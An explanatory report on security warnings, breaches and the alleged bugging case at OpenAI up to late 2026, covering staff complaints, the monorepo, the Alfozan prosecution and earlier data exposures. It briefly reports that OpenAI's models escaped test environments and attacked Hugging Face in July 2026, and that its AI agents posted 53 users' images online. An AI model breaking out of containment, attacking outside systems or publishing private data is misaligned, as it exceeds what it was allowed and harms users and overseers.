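# Security warnings, breaches and staff departures at OpenAI before the November 2026 reports

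## What Reuters reported in November 2026

On 3 November 2026 the news agency Reuters reported that employees of OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, had warned for years about weak protection of the company's secrets. The article was prompted by OpenAI's disclosure in October that it had found a recording device planted in an executive conference room. Reuters wrote that "a number of former employees" were not surprised. Reprints include Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026), which carries the Reuters byline, and AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026).

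According to the technology news outlet The Information, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI, an AI research organisation, in 2015. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022. According to Reuters, AI has since become a strategic asset for the United States, putting American companies under pressure to keep their technology from foreign rivals.

The complaints were about operational security, the everyday practices that protect an organisation against theft and intrusion and keep its sensitive information from people who should not have it. Operational security is separate from AI safety, which means preventing harm done by the AI itself, so a company could be careful about one but not the other.

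On 13 October, the Justice Department said that federal agents had arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, then an OpenAI engineer, and charged him with installing the recording device. The charge is an allegation that no court has tried. An insider threat is the risk that someone with legitimate access, such as an employee, steals or leaks information. The day after the announcement, DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) reported in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* that researchers think AI companies need tighter limits on what their employees can reach. These limits are called access control, and they include the rules and technical barriers that determine who may see or change a file, a system or a room.

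### Warnings to leaders and the board

Reuters cites five people familiar with the matter for its central claim, that some staff raised concerns about OpenAI's security practices even before ChatGPT launched. Employees took their concerns to top leaders and the board, and some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors like Google and Anthropic than about security.

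Reuters attached the early date to concerns that staff raised "internally", and its next sentence, about leaders and the board, has no date. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026) combines the two statements, so that employees go to senior leaders and the board before the launch. That may well be what happened, but Reuters did not quite write it, and the difference matters for establishing which leaders heard what, and when.

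According to the five people, the employees who had complained argued that OpenAI's controls were so lax that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get sensitive information about its technology with relative ease. The employees were judging how hard a theft would be, not reporting that one had happened. Radar Digital's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of the Reuters article, notes that such testimony does not by itself show that the weaknesses led to any leak.

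Reuters asked OpenAI about the employees' concerns and their view that management had not acted on them. Elana Widmann, a spokesperson, replied that OpenAI is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and therefore invests heavily in a security programme against insiders, cybercriminals and nation-states. Widmann said the company's recent actions show that programme "doing its job: identifying risks and responding decisively".

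OpenAI is a plausible target. Fortune (2024) reported in October 2024 that a suspected China-based group had e-mailed malware to OpenAI staff, but the attack failed. Three weeks after the Reuters article, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the chief executive of the intelligence company Strider thinks spies now go after big technology companies "in the same way" as they go after countries.

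Widmann's remark about recent actions is harder to use because the published statement does not list them. They may include the discovery of the recorder and the departure of three researchers who, OpenAI said, had violated its protocols for handling sensitive information, which CBS News covered in *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. Both are examples of detection, but a company can be good at catching people and still give too many employees access to too much information, which was the complaint. Widmann also did not address, in that statement, what leaders did when employees came to them. The five people's testimony does not settle this either because, as Radar Digital points out, it cannot establish that all the old warnings went unanswered.

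OpenAI had made a similar defence before. In July 2024 the New York Times revealed that a hacker had broken into the company's internal employee discussion forum. OpenAI had told its staff about the intrusion in April 2023 but had not told the public (Fortune, 2024). Matt Knight, OpenAI's head of security, responded, "We started investing in security years before ChatGPT" (The Star, *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*, 2024). Knight and the five people can both be right, because a company can spend money on security for years while some of its staff think it spends too little or on the wrong things.

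### The shared code

In the article's most concrete claim, the five people said OpenAI stored most of its code in a monorepo, a single store for the code of many projects. Anyone at OpenAI with access to the code could therefore see the details underlying many of the company's projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work.

A monorepo is a normal way to organise software. *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) explains that a monorepo makes it easier for engineers to work across the whole codebase, but lacks the isolation between projects that separate repositories provide. If each project has its own repository and its own list of permitted users, an intruder who takes over one engineer's account can reach only the projects that engineer works on. In a monorepo without further restrictions, the intruder can read everything in it. A malicious employee has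 the same access without needing to break in.

The five people also said that the size and complexity of OpenAI's monorepo may once have deterred some intruders, but that AI agents can now work through that much code. If they are right, an arrangement that looked tolerable in 2022 could have become much riskier by 2026 without anyone at OpenAI changing it.

OpenAI did not deny having a monorepo, but said that much of its most sensitive work sits in separate code repositories with strict access controls. It also said that the monorepo contains neither all of its code nor the critical details of its models, such as the model weights. Weights are the numerical values that determine how a trained AI model behaves, so anyone who copies them has a copy of the model.

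This reply addresses the worst fear, that any engineer with access to the code could take ChatGPT's underlying model, but it leaves most of the employees' narrower complaint unanswered. A company can store its weights separately from most of its code, and "much" of the most sensitive work is not all of it. Even without the weights, a rival could use the code to learn how a company trains and runs its models. The two sides disagree over how much sensitive material remained in the shared store, and neither gave a figure.

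Some of this was public from a named source well before November 2026. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, mentioned "a giant monorepo", mostly in Python, in an essay about working there, and Willison (2025) quoted the passage in July 2025. In September 2026, *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI's GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that outsiders had reached the company's code store. Anyone following the subject closely would have known by then that the monorepo existed and that a skilled team could get to it. Reuters added that employees had complained internally about the monorepo.

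### Research documents and testing tools

The five people described a similar worry about research documentation, much of which OpenAI had kept on GitHub, where programmers store and share code, and on Slack, a workplace chat service. Some employees feared that motivated actors could find crucial information there. French-Owen's essay lends some support on this point too. It featured the company's dependence on Slack prominently enough that Windows Central used it in the headline *Inside OpenAI's Slack-driven evolution*.

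OpenAI replied that it has restricted access to sensitive work. This is the best supported of the company's replies, because a Reuters source who passed on the complaints also confirmed this. Reuters does not say when OpenAI made the change, so the older arrangement might have ended in 2023 or in the summer of 2026.

The article also included a complaint about the systems OpenAI uses to test its models, which summaries describe slightly differently. According to Radar Digital, three sources said that researchers' changes to internal testing tools did not always go through regular security reviews, which could leave vulnerabilities behind. EconoTimes says more broadly that nobody regularly reviewed the internal environments themselves. These are different faults, because a security team could inspect a system every few months and still miss a change that a researcher made the week after an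 inspection.

A test environment is a closed computer system where a company tries out a model that is not meant to leave it. A hole in the system is a security problem because an intruder may get in, and it can also become a safety problem because the model may get out. Models had got out by November 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that in July OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In August OpenAI published a technical report on the attack, and Modern Action's *OpenAI received warnings about model security breaches* (2026) summarised the company's admission that it had overlooked several warning signs. A month later Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents.

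Neither Radar Digital nor EconoTimes connects these events to the missing reviews in retelling the Reuters article, and the three sources' claim is too general to establish a connection. OpenAI said it now reviews its internal tools periodically, but neither retelling records any denial by the company about earlier years.

### The case for moving fast

Reuters presented the matter as a trade-off rather than plain negligence. Extra layers of security can delay work on AI and take up engineers' time, and they might complicate the enormous stock-market listings that OpenAI and Anthropic are planning. According to EconoTimes, Reuters also noted that the companies' comparatively open research practices help them recruit people and encourage creative work. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, described the competitive pressure in a post on X, writing that AI leaders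 "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

On this view, the monorepo and the research notes on Slack made work faster and researchers happier, at the risk of a larger loss if someone turned out to be a thief. The employees who complained thought this was a bad trade-off, and it may be one across the industry, too. *Funcionários da OpenAI alertaram por anos sobre falhas de segurança* (Antonelli, 2026) introduces the story to Brazilian readers with cases of improper access and intrusion at Google and Anthropic as well as at OpenAI.

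Two people told Reuters that OpenAI had begun to shift its strategy through an internal initiative that included reassigning engineers in August. On 2 November, the day before the article appeared, OpenAI announced plans for a further "security sprint" with outside researchers.

### How far unnamed sources can be trusted

The accounts of five people are good evidence for the claim about where OpenAI kept its code. Many employees would know this first-hand, and OpenAI had strong reason to contradict the claim if it was false. Instead, OpenAI took the monorepo for granted in its reply. The five accounts are much weaker evidence for the claim about management's priorities, because they conveyed a conclusion that some staff drew from some meetings, and the managers in those meetings may remember them differently.

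Anonymity also makes it hard to know how many independent witnesses there are. "People familiar with the matter" might have given the warnings, received them or heard about them afterwards. If two of the five learned of a conversation with the board from the same colleague, they count as one witness to it. Readers cannot check this, though Reuters's reporters presumably could. E-mails are better evidence in this respect because each has a date, a recipient and a fixed wording. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article from September, describes e-mails in which two employees warned top executives.

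The fact that staff complained should also count as only weak evidence, because almost any company of OpenAI's size will employ some people who think security gets too little attention, and a reporter who looks for them will probably find them. The details of the complaints should count for more, and several have some support. The monorepo existed, one source confirmed that OpenAI later restricted access to sensitive work, and the company describes regular reviews as a current practice.

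Reuters opened the article with its vaguest detail, that "a number of" former employees were not surprised, which could mean a few people or dozens. 凤凰网's *OpenAI高管会议室被安放窃听设备，前员工称此前已警告安全漏洞多年* (2026) changed this to "many" former employees, and in its headline, former employees say they had warned about the security holes for years. Reuters wrote neither of these things. The former employees who were not surprised, the employees who complained and the five people who talked to Reuters may be largely the same group, or they may hardly overlap.

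Even if every former employee had expected such an incident, that would not show that the practices they criticised made the recording possible. Those practices concern code, documents and testing tools, while the charge is that a man who worked for the company put a recorder in a conference room. Splitting up a monorepo would not have prevented an employee from entering the room. Radar Digital states that nobody has shown that the practices led to the recording. The nearest thing to a connection is a further allegation that Alfozan used an internal AI tool to search for documents about executives' dealings with Saudi Arabia. That is relevant to how much an engineer could look up, but not to how the recorder got into the room.

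### Earlier episodes

The former employees had more than their own memories to go on. These episodes were already public when the article appeared:

| Date | Episode | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | OpenAI tells its staff about the forum hack | Fortune |
| 2 July 2024 | An engineer points out that ChatGPT's Mac app stores conversations unencrypted | Fortune |
| 4 July 2024 | The New York Times makes the 2023 forum hack public | Fortune |
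| 9 October 2024 | OpenAI discloses a failed phishing attack on its staff | Fortune |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's models attack Hugging Face | Fortune |
| August 2026 | OpenAI publishes a technical report on the Hugging Face incident | Modern Action |
| 18 September 2026 | News breaks that outside researchers reached OpenAI's GitHub repository | Deutscher |
| 26 September 2026 | Axios reports that AI companies are investigating tens of thousands of incidents | Mills |
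| 29 September 2026 | The New York Times reports on two employees' warning e-mails | The Straits Times |
| 30 September 2026 | OpenAI finds the recording device | Radar Digital |
| 1 October 2026 | News breaks that three researchers have left over their handling of sensitive information | CBS News |
| 13 October 2026 | The Justice Department announces the charge against Alfozan | AsiaOne |

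## What the court papers say about the recording device

Prosecutors have charged Alfozan with a single count under the Wiretap Act, the federal law against secretly intercepting conversations. The charge is narrower than the talk of spying around the case. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) describes the offence as "using or endeavoring to use" a device to intercept speech. An attempt is therefore enough, and prosecutors need not prove that the recorder picked up any conversation. A conviction could bring up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $250,000 and up to three years' supervision after prison.

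The count began as a criminal complaint, unsealed on 13 October 2026, with an affidavit (a sworn statement) by an FBI agent. The complaint gives only the government's side, and Alfozan has pleaded not guilty.

### August to October 2026

Alfozan joined OpenAI in July 2025 and worked as an engineer on a product team, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*. The alleged preparations began on 17 August 2026, when he started asking an internal AI tool about OpenAI's addresses, meeting rooms and calendars. The questions continued until 16 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), which relays the BBC's reading of the complaint. Any new employee might ask some of them, such as how many people a room holds, but others were odder for a product engineer, such as where "leadership and exec" meetings took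 place and where outside partners usually met with the company.

About a week after the questions stopped, someone began using an AI chatbot to design a recorder. Prosecutors say it was Alfozan, using an account linked to his wife, whom the complaint does not charge. *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) quotes prompts from 24 to 30 September about building "a continuous audio recorder", adding live listening and encrypting the memory card, and then about a second and a third unit. Prosecutors attribute the account to him because it referred to his own chatbot account and the two accounts shared identifiers and internet addresses. The shared internet addresses are weak evidence, since married couples often share one.

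Bot Mutiny reports that on 27 and 28 September, someone allegedly used the same account to ask about the recorder's MAC address, a code that identifies a particular piece of hardware. OpenAI did not find the recorder until 30 September. If prosecutors have the dates right, whoever typed those prompts knew about the device before OpenAI's security team did. The defence can still dispute who typed them, and Alfozan's first lawyer, William Pernik, promised to investigate "who was responsible".

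OpenAI concluded that someone installed the device on about 28 September. Its firmware, the software built into it, was compiled that same day, and cameras showed Alfozan near the room from 2:18 to 6:30 p.m. According to Gioino, cameras showed him there on ten days in September. But OpenAI had no camera inside the room at the time, so the evidence about who installed the recorder is circumstantial.

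Two days later staff found it, wrapped in toilet paper, in a USB port on the back of a television. It was a thumb-sized circuit board, made by a company in Shenzhen, with a microphone and a slot for a memory card. OpenAI then worked with the FBI, and by 5 October there was a camera in the room. At 1:20 that afternoon the camera filmed Alfozan looking behind the television.

He also left a bag in a printer room that day. Security staff opened it, found his wallet, his ID and a second board of the same make, and removed the board. Alfozan collected the bag from lost property the next day, then complained in writing that someone had stolen a credit card, about $500 in cash, headphones, sunglasses and a power bank. Gioino's article does not list a recording board among the items he reported stolen. Prosecutors can argue that an innocent owner would have asked for the board back. The defence can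 reply that if the cash did go missing, somebody else may have handled the bag.

Two reports from December date the installation to 5 October, which conflicts with the Justice Department's chronology. A photo caption in KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) describes the footage as showing Alfozan "planting" the device that day, and Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) repeats this. In the Justice Department's chronology, OpenAI had already found the recorder five days earlier, and the footage shows someone checking on it.

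Federal agents arrested Alfozan on 9 October. He first appeared in court on 13 October, and OpenAI fired him.

### What he could reach

If the allegations are true, this is a clear case of an insider threat, because Alfozan did not have to break into the building or any computer to get near the room. His job gave him a reason to be there and access to a tool that could show who met where.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice, he had no authority to enter that conference room or join meetings in it. Only executives and their assistants could reserve it. OpenAI's leaders met there and briefed government officials and business partners, so a recorder could have picked up research, product plans and the company's dealings with governments. Someone can be prosecuted for entering without authority whether or not the door was locked, so the charge is little evidence of how well OpenAI had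 protected the room.

The internal tool was another weakness. Investigators could later reconstruct the questions put to it, so OpenAI had kept some record of them. It is unclear whether anyone looked at that record before 30 September. Gioino asked OpenAI whether it had received an alert about the prompts before it found the device, but the company had not replied when the article was published.

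An alarm for the questions about rooms would have been hard to design, since assistants and event staff presumably ask the same things every day. But few product engineers would need documents on executives' dealings with Saudi Arabia, which Alfozan allegedly searched for, and a system that limited the tool's answers to what each employee's job required might have withheld them.

### OpenAI's account of the discovery

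OpenAI announced the discovery in a post on X, calling the recorder a "sophisticated recording device". It later said that the device was designed to evade detection, with advanced encryption and audio monitoring, and that OpenAI had evidence Alfozan planned to place more of them, according to ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (2026). The prompts about a second and third unit and the board in the bag fit the claim that he planned to place more. The word "sophisticated" is more debatable, because the board was an off-the-shelf product and any sophistication was in the software and in hiding the device.

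Bot Mutiny reports that the company also told the BBC its AI models had helped it "understand the device and where it had come from". That could mean that a model worked out who made the board, who programmed it, or that Alfozan was responsible. The evidence Gioino reports from the affidavit consists of camera footage, logs and the contents of a bag, which a person could have pieced together without a model's help.

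The models may still have done something useful, such as reading the firmware. Gioino notes that it is unknown whether the chatbot on the wife's account was ChatGPT. If it was, OpenAI could have found the account by searching its own records for the recorder's MAC address. Nobody has confirmed this, and so far the company's claim is the only evidence that the models helped identify Alfozan.

OpenAI also said it had "no indications" at that time that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data, a list that does not include conversations or internal documents.

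### The Saudi connection

The complaint does not allege spying, as Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) points out, but senior officials described the case in stronger terms. Kash Patel, the FBI's director, said that protecting American technology was among the bureau's "highest counterintelligence priorities", and Craig Missakian, the US Attorney in San Francisco, called the matter one "of national security".

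In a memo filed on 18 October, prosecutors asked the court to keep Alfozan in jail until trial. They wrote that throughout 2025 and 2026 he had been in frequent contact on WhatsApp with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family, who was trying to recruit him to an AI venture in Saudi Arabia. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), citing WIRED, quotes a message from May 2026 telling Alfozan that his home country needed him more than the United States did. He allegedly answered "100", which prosecutors read as agreement.

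They also described what Saudi officials did after the arrest. The consulate offered to work with a bail bonds firm to help fund his release. His wife and infant son left the country the next day on one-way tickets that a Saudi military official had booked and paid for, according to ABC News. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026) reports that the tickets were in business class. But in WIRED's version, as Bot Mutiny relays it, his wife left before the flight on her ticket from the Saudi government.

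Prosecutors do not allege in any of these filings, as the press has reported them, that the Saudi state directed the recording. They deliberately left the motive open, writing in the October memo that Alfozan might have wanted to help his own business prospects, "or to provide aid (to) a foreign government, or both", and that his conduct was criminal in any case. Six days later, EconoTimes' *FBI Weighs Additional Economic Espionage Charge in OpenAI Recorder Case* (2026) reported that investigators were considering whether he had planned to share information with Saudi officials, but no economic espionage charge had followed. A month after that, Moon (2026) published an article headlined *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*, which is a much weaker claim than that he acted on the government's orders.

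The contacts are suggestive, but they have more ordinary explanations. Consulates do help citizens arrested abroad, although a military official buying plane tickets is less usual. The royal also wanted Alfozan to leave OpenAI, whereas anyone running a spy inside the company would presumably want him to stay. That is not conclusive, because an engineer could take recordings to his next job, and the prosecutors' theory about business prospects may amount to that.

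### The defence

Pernik told the BBC that the allegations "appear wholly out of character" and asked the public to withhold judgment. Most of the defence's published arguments address the claim that Alfozan would flee, because that was the issue before the court.

His lawyers argued that he bought the family's one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia more than two weeks before the alleged installation. The couple meant to spend his paternity leave of about two months there after the birth of their son. Their flight was on 12 October, three days after the arrest, so prosecutors said he had been "mere days" from absconding.

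The early purchase is good evidence that he didn't book the flight in a panic after OpenAI found the recorder. It is weaker evidence against his having planned both the recording and the trip, because the alleged questions about meeting rooms began on 17 August, probably before he bought the tickets.

His lawyers also pointed to his ties to the United States. He had lived there for 15 years, studied at MIT and the University of California, Berkeley, and been a permanent resident since 2020. He had a citizenship interview in November, which is evidence that he planned to come back. But it would have fallen in the middle of a two-month leave, so he would have had to interrupt the trip or move the date.

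Even the messages to the royal help Alfozan a little. According to prosecutors, he wrote that he would not leave OpenAI until his stock had vested, meaning that the shares he earned by staying were his to keep. This suggests that he was willing to move to Saudi Arabia eventually, but also that he had a financial reason not to disappear in October, at least before he came under suspicion.

### Detention and release

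On 19 October, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan held, finding a "significant" risk that he would not return to court. EconoTimes' *Judge Denies Former OpenAI Engineer Bail Despite $1 Million Asset Pledge* (2026) reported that the defence had offered about $1 million in assets and the Saudi consulate's backing. The Saudi offer seems to have hurt his case more than it helped. According to KQED, Tse cited the "possibly limitless" sum that the Saudi government might pay. Bail discourages defendants from fleeing because they would lose money, and a defendant whose government will cover that loss has much less reason to stay.

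Alfozan then asked for a speedy trial. On 17 November, District Judge Vince Chhabria set the trial for 20 January 2027 and said he was worried that the defence was not getting all the evidence it should (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*). Prosecutors had until 24 November to hand over FBI reports. They were also contesting the defence's plan to review the evidence with Anthropic's AI model, Claude.

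The same week, a new lawyer, David Rizk, asked for Alfozan's release. Rizk wrote that prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" that his client was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. This is the defence's summary of what prosecutors conceded. Prosecutors objected to Rizk's conclusion, replying that he assumed "without support" that their investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026).

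Tse agreed to the release on 24 November, on a $1 million bond and with an ankle monitor. Alfozan was to pay $500,000 himself and three long-term friends guaranteed the rest, with no Saudi money this time, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," Tse said. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* also reported that the judge cited insufficient evidence of spying for the Saudi government. Tse was ruling on bail, based on the evidence then before him. His decision does not clear Alfozan of the wiretapping charge or stop prosecutors from bringing another charge.

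They filed a motion to revoke his release the next day, arguing that his Saudi ties gave him as much reason to flee as they had in October. His attorney replied that he was complying fully with the conditions of his release. KQED reported on 3 December that the court would hear the motion that afternoon.

### What the recorder captured

Prosecutors have not disclosed what, if anything, was on the recorder's memory card. OpenAI made a forensic copy of it, but "none of the files on it could be recovered or decrypted", the FBI agent wrote. OpenAI and the Justice Department have called the contents encrypted, while the affidavit, as Gioino notes, says only that they "may have been". The difference matters because encrypted files would show that the card contained data, whereas unreadable ones might be damaged or empty.

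Moon reported on 24 November that prosecutors had accused Alfozan of uploading files to Dropbox and photographing confidential files. According to Focal News, prosecutors wrote in the 25 November motion that investigators had found dozens of recordings of meetings and conversations. They said at least one involved representatives of a foreign government and many may contain trade secrets. Some came with AI-generated transcripts that Alfozan had allegedly sorted by date and content. Prosecutors said the evidence "strongly suggests" that he "recorded many meetings that he had no authority to, and did not, attend".

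If that is true, it is far worse for Alfozan than the October complaint, and worse for OpenAI too. It would mean that a good deal of confidential material left the company's control through recorded meetings and photographed files. This would not contradict the company's statement about weights, source code and customer data, since the recordings and photographs are none of these.

The report of the motion does not identify the device that made the recordings. The recorder behind the television probably didn't make most of them, because by the government's own dates it was in place for only about two days. A phone could have made some, or a recorder that he placed earlier and later removed. His alleged presence near the room on ten days in September would be consistent with an earlier recorder, but equally consistent with an engineer working nearby.

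## Breaches and data exposures at OpenAI since 2023

Early in 2023, a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its AI technology from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work. Two people familiar with the incident described it to the New York Times, whose article The Star reprinted. Nobody disputes that this breach happened, but no court has yet tested the separate claim that someone recorded OpenAI's meetings.

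### The 2023 forum hack

The hacker took what researchers had written about OpenAI's technology but, according to the two people, did not get into the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its models. Silicon UK's *Hacker Stole OpenAI Internal Documents* adds that the stolen material did not include the code behind those systems.

How bad that was depends on what they had written. A post explaining why one training method worked better than another could save a competitor months of experiments, while a post about next week's demonstration might be worth nothing. Nobody has published which discussions the hacker read, how long the access lasted or how the hacker got in, so outsiders can't tell how much OpenAI lost.

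The hack is still the closest public match for one complaint in the November 2026 Reuters article, that a motivated actor could find crucial information where OpenAI's researchers wrote things down. The timing also fits, because the first concerns in AsiaOne's reprint predate ChatGPT's launch and the hack came within months of that launch. This does not mean anyone had warned about the forum in particular.

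Executives told employees about the hack at an all-hands meeting in the San Francisco office in April 2023. They also told the board, at the same meeting, according to FOX Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach*. They did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They did not tell the FBI or any other law enforcement agency either. They thought the hacker was a private person who, as far as they knew, had no links to any foreign state, so they saw no danger to national security.

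OpenAI's reason for not telling the public is fairly easy to defend. American data-breach laws mostly cover personal information, so a company that loses only its own research notes usually has no duty to announce it. OpenAI also had no public shareholders to inform.

Their reason for not telling the FBI is weaker. Nobody has explained how the executives worked out who the hacker was, and even a private individual can sell stolen secrets to a government. The FBI is also better placed than a software company to find out whether a hacker has foreign ties. Because the executives kept the matter from the FBI, nobody outside OpenAI would check their belief. In 2026, by contrast, the company was working with the FBI within days of finding the recorder.

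The public learned of the hack on 4 July 2024, about fifteen months after the staff did. OpenAI did not deny it. Jackson (2024) reported in *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* that a spokesperson told TechRepublic the company had "identified and fixed the underlying issue".

The news had made some employees fear that China or another adversary could steal AI technology that might one day endanger national security, and question how seriously OpenAI took security. Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of the critics, sent the board a memo about the risk of foreign theft. Liz Bourgeois, another spokesperson, said OpenAI disagreed with his description of its security, including this incident.

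The disagreement was partly about how much harm a theft of OpenAI's technology could do. The Times wrote that there was little evidence that the AI of the day posed a significant national security risk. Daniela Amodei, the president of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, told the paper that it would "probably not" be hugely harmful to society if someone else owned her company's latest technology. If she was right, the forum hack mainly threatened OpenAI's commercial interests.

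But the worried employees were thinking about later models, and the executives' theory about the hacker is not very reassuring on that point. If one person without government backing could get into the forum, a well-funded intelligence service presumably could have too.

OpenAI may have had a second security incident. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Aschenbrenner said that "a major security incident" happened a few weeks after he first wrote his memo, when he was already working at OpenAI. The Times thought he meant the forum hack. But according to Silicon UK, Bourgeois said that OpenAI had dealt with that hack and told the board about it before Aschenbrenner joined. If both have their dates right, he meant a different incident. A footnote to the interview transcript says that an item once linked at that point was not the incident he meant, but it does not identify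 the right one.

### Exposures of customer data

OpenAI was much quicker to disclose a fault that affected its customers that same spring. It took ChatGPT offline on Monday 20 March 2023 because some users could see the titles of other people's conversations. By Friday, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says a bug leaked sensitive ChatGPT user data*, OpenAI had published an explanation and said the fault might also have exposed payment details.

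OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* explains how this happened. ChatGPT's servers kept frequently used information about users in Redis, a fast data store, to avoid querying the main database every time. Requests to Redis and its answers travelled over a shared pool of connections. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before receiving the answer, the answer stayed in the connection, and the next request to use that connection could receive it. This usually caused an error, but sometimes the leftover answer was the type of data the second request expected, and a user saw a stranger's details.

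The exposed details included names, e-mail addresses, payment addresses, and the expiry date and last four digits of credit cards. These details may have been visible for 1.2% of the subscribers to the paid version, ChatGPT Plus, who were active during a nine-hour window. OpenAI believed that the number of people whose data someone else saw was "extremely low", but it did not give the number. It gave neither a number nor a percentage for the users whose conversation titles were visible.

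The bug was in redis-py, an open-source library that OpenAI did not write. But a change OpenAI made to its server at 1 a.m. that Monday caused a spike in cancelled requests, which triggered the bug. Afterwards the company added a check that data returned from Redis belonged to the user who had requested it. That check would probably have prevented the leak, so OpenAI is partly to blame.

The Mixpanel exposure of November 2025 was more clearly another company's fault. OpenAI used Mixpanel, an analytics company, to study how people used the website for its API, the service through which developers build on OpenAI's models. According to SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users’ account data* (2025), hackers broke into some of Mixpanel's systems with a phishing text message, which tricks the recipient into giving them access.

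The hackers who attacked Mixpanel exported a file with names, e-mail addresses, approximate locations, account identifiers and details of users' browsers. Mixpanel noticed the attack on 8 or 9 November (sources differ) and gave OpenAI the affected data on 25 November. OpenAI disclosed the breach the next day. It wrote in *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) that the hackers had not obtained conversations, passwords or payment details.

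OpenAI did not say how many people's data was in the file. In December it corrected its description of those affected to include "a limited number" of ordinary ChatGPT users, such as people who had sent requests to its help centre. OpenAI said it had already notified these users along with everyone else. The company stopped using Mixpanel and began wider security reviews of its suppliers.

OpenAI accurately said that this "was not a breach of OpenAI's systems", but it had chosen to give an analytics supplier customers' names and e-mail addresses. A company can often measure how people use a website without sharing either. OpenAI warned customers that criminals could use the stolen details to write convincing phishing messages.

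In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online. No hacker or supplier was involved. Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz (2026) reported in *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* that the agents had access to the images because OpenAI uses customers' data, after an anonymisation process, for part of its training. Businesses' data is exempt, but ordinary ChatGPT users have to opt out.

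OpenAI declined to say when the agents had posted the images or whether they showed real people. Most of the images had been removed by the time of the announcement. The number of images, 53, was small, but customers had less reason to foresee their publication than the theft of an e-mail address. Few people who upload a picture to a chatbot expect another program to publish it.

### Attacks on employees and their tools

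In 2024, SweetSpecter, a suspected China-based group, targeted OpenAI employees' computers. Its methods suggest that it was not after customer data. The group e-mailed some OpenAI staff, posing as a ChatGPT user who needed help, and attached a file called "some problems.zip". According to OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024), anyone who opened the file inside would have seen a document listing plausible ChatGPT error messages while the file installed a program that let the attackers run commands, take screenshots and copy data.

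OpenAI learned of the campaign in May 2024 from what it called "a credible source", whose security team had spotted the e-mails. OpenAI contacted the employees it believed the group had targeted and found that its existing defences had kept the messages out of their work accounts. The group had also written to employees' personal accounts, which a company's filters do not protect. OpenAI described the attempts as failed but did not explain what happened to the messages sent to personal accounts.

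The investigation found ChatGPT accounts that the same group was apparently using to research software vulnerabilities and to ask which attachment names would get past filters. OpenAI banned the accounts and made the case public on 9 October 2024, about five months after the tip, when it published *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024). Fiegerman (2024) noted in *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees* that China's government has repeatedly denied American accusations of hacking.

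By 2026 attackers were reaching OpenAI through software its engineers used every day. Programmers download free libraries, often automatically, so anyone who slips malicious code into a popular one can get it onto thousands of companies' machines. OpenAI disclosed two of these supply-chain attacks within five weeks.

The first involved Axios, a widely used software library unrelated to the news outlet Axios. On 31 March 2026, an automated process at OpenAI downloaded and ran a malicious version of the library. The process had access to a signing certificate, which Macs use to confirm that an app comes from OpenAI. A thief who copied the certificate could have made a fake ChatGPT app look genuine. OpenAI concluded from the timing that the malware had probably not copied the certificate, but replaced it anyway and required Mac users to update their apps. *OpenAI flags software supply chain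 scare* (Axios, 2026) reported that Google had linked the wider campaign to a North Korean group.

OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), published ten days after the attack, gives the root cause as a misconfiguration in the company's own process. The process identified a piece of software by a movable label instead of a fixed fingerprint, so the software could change without anyone at OpenAI approving the change. The process also lacked a setting to delay accepting newly released packages, which helps because other users often discover malicious code soon after its release.

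The second attack came through TanStack, another collection of free programming tools. This time the malware reached two employees' devices and took what OpenAI called "limited credential material" from internal code repositories. Credentials are the passwords and keys that give access to other systems. The repositories also held signing certificates for OpenAI's apps, so the company had to replace the certificates for the second time in two months. OpenAI found no sign that the attackers had used the stolen credentials or taken any code.

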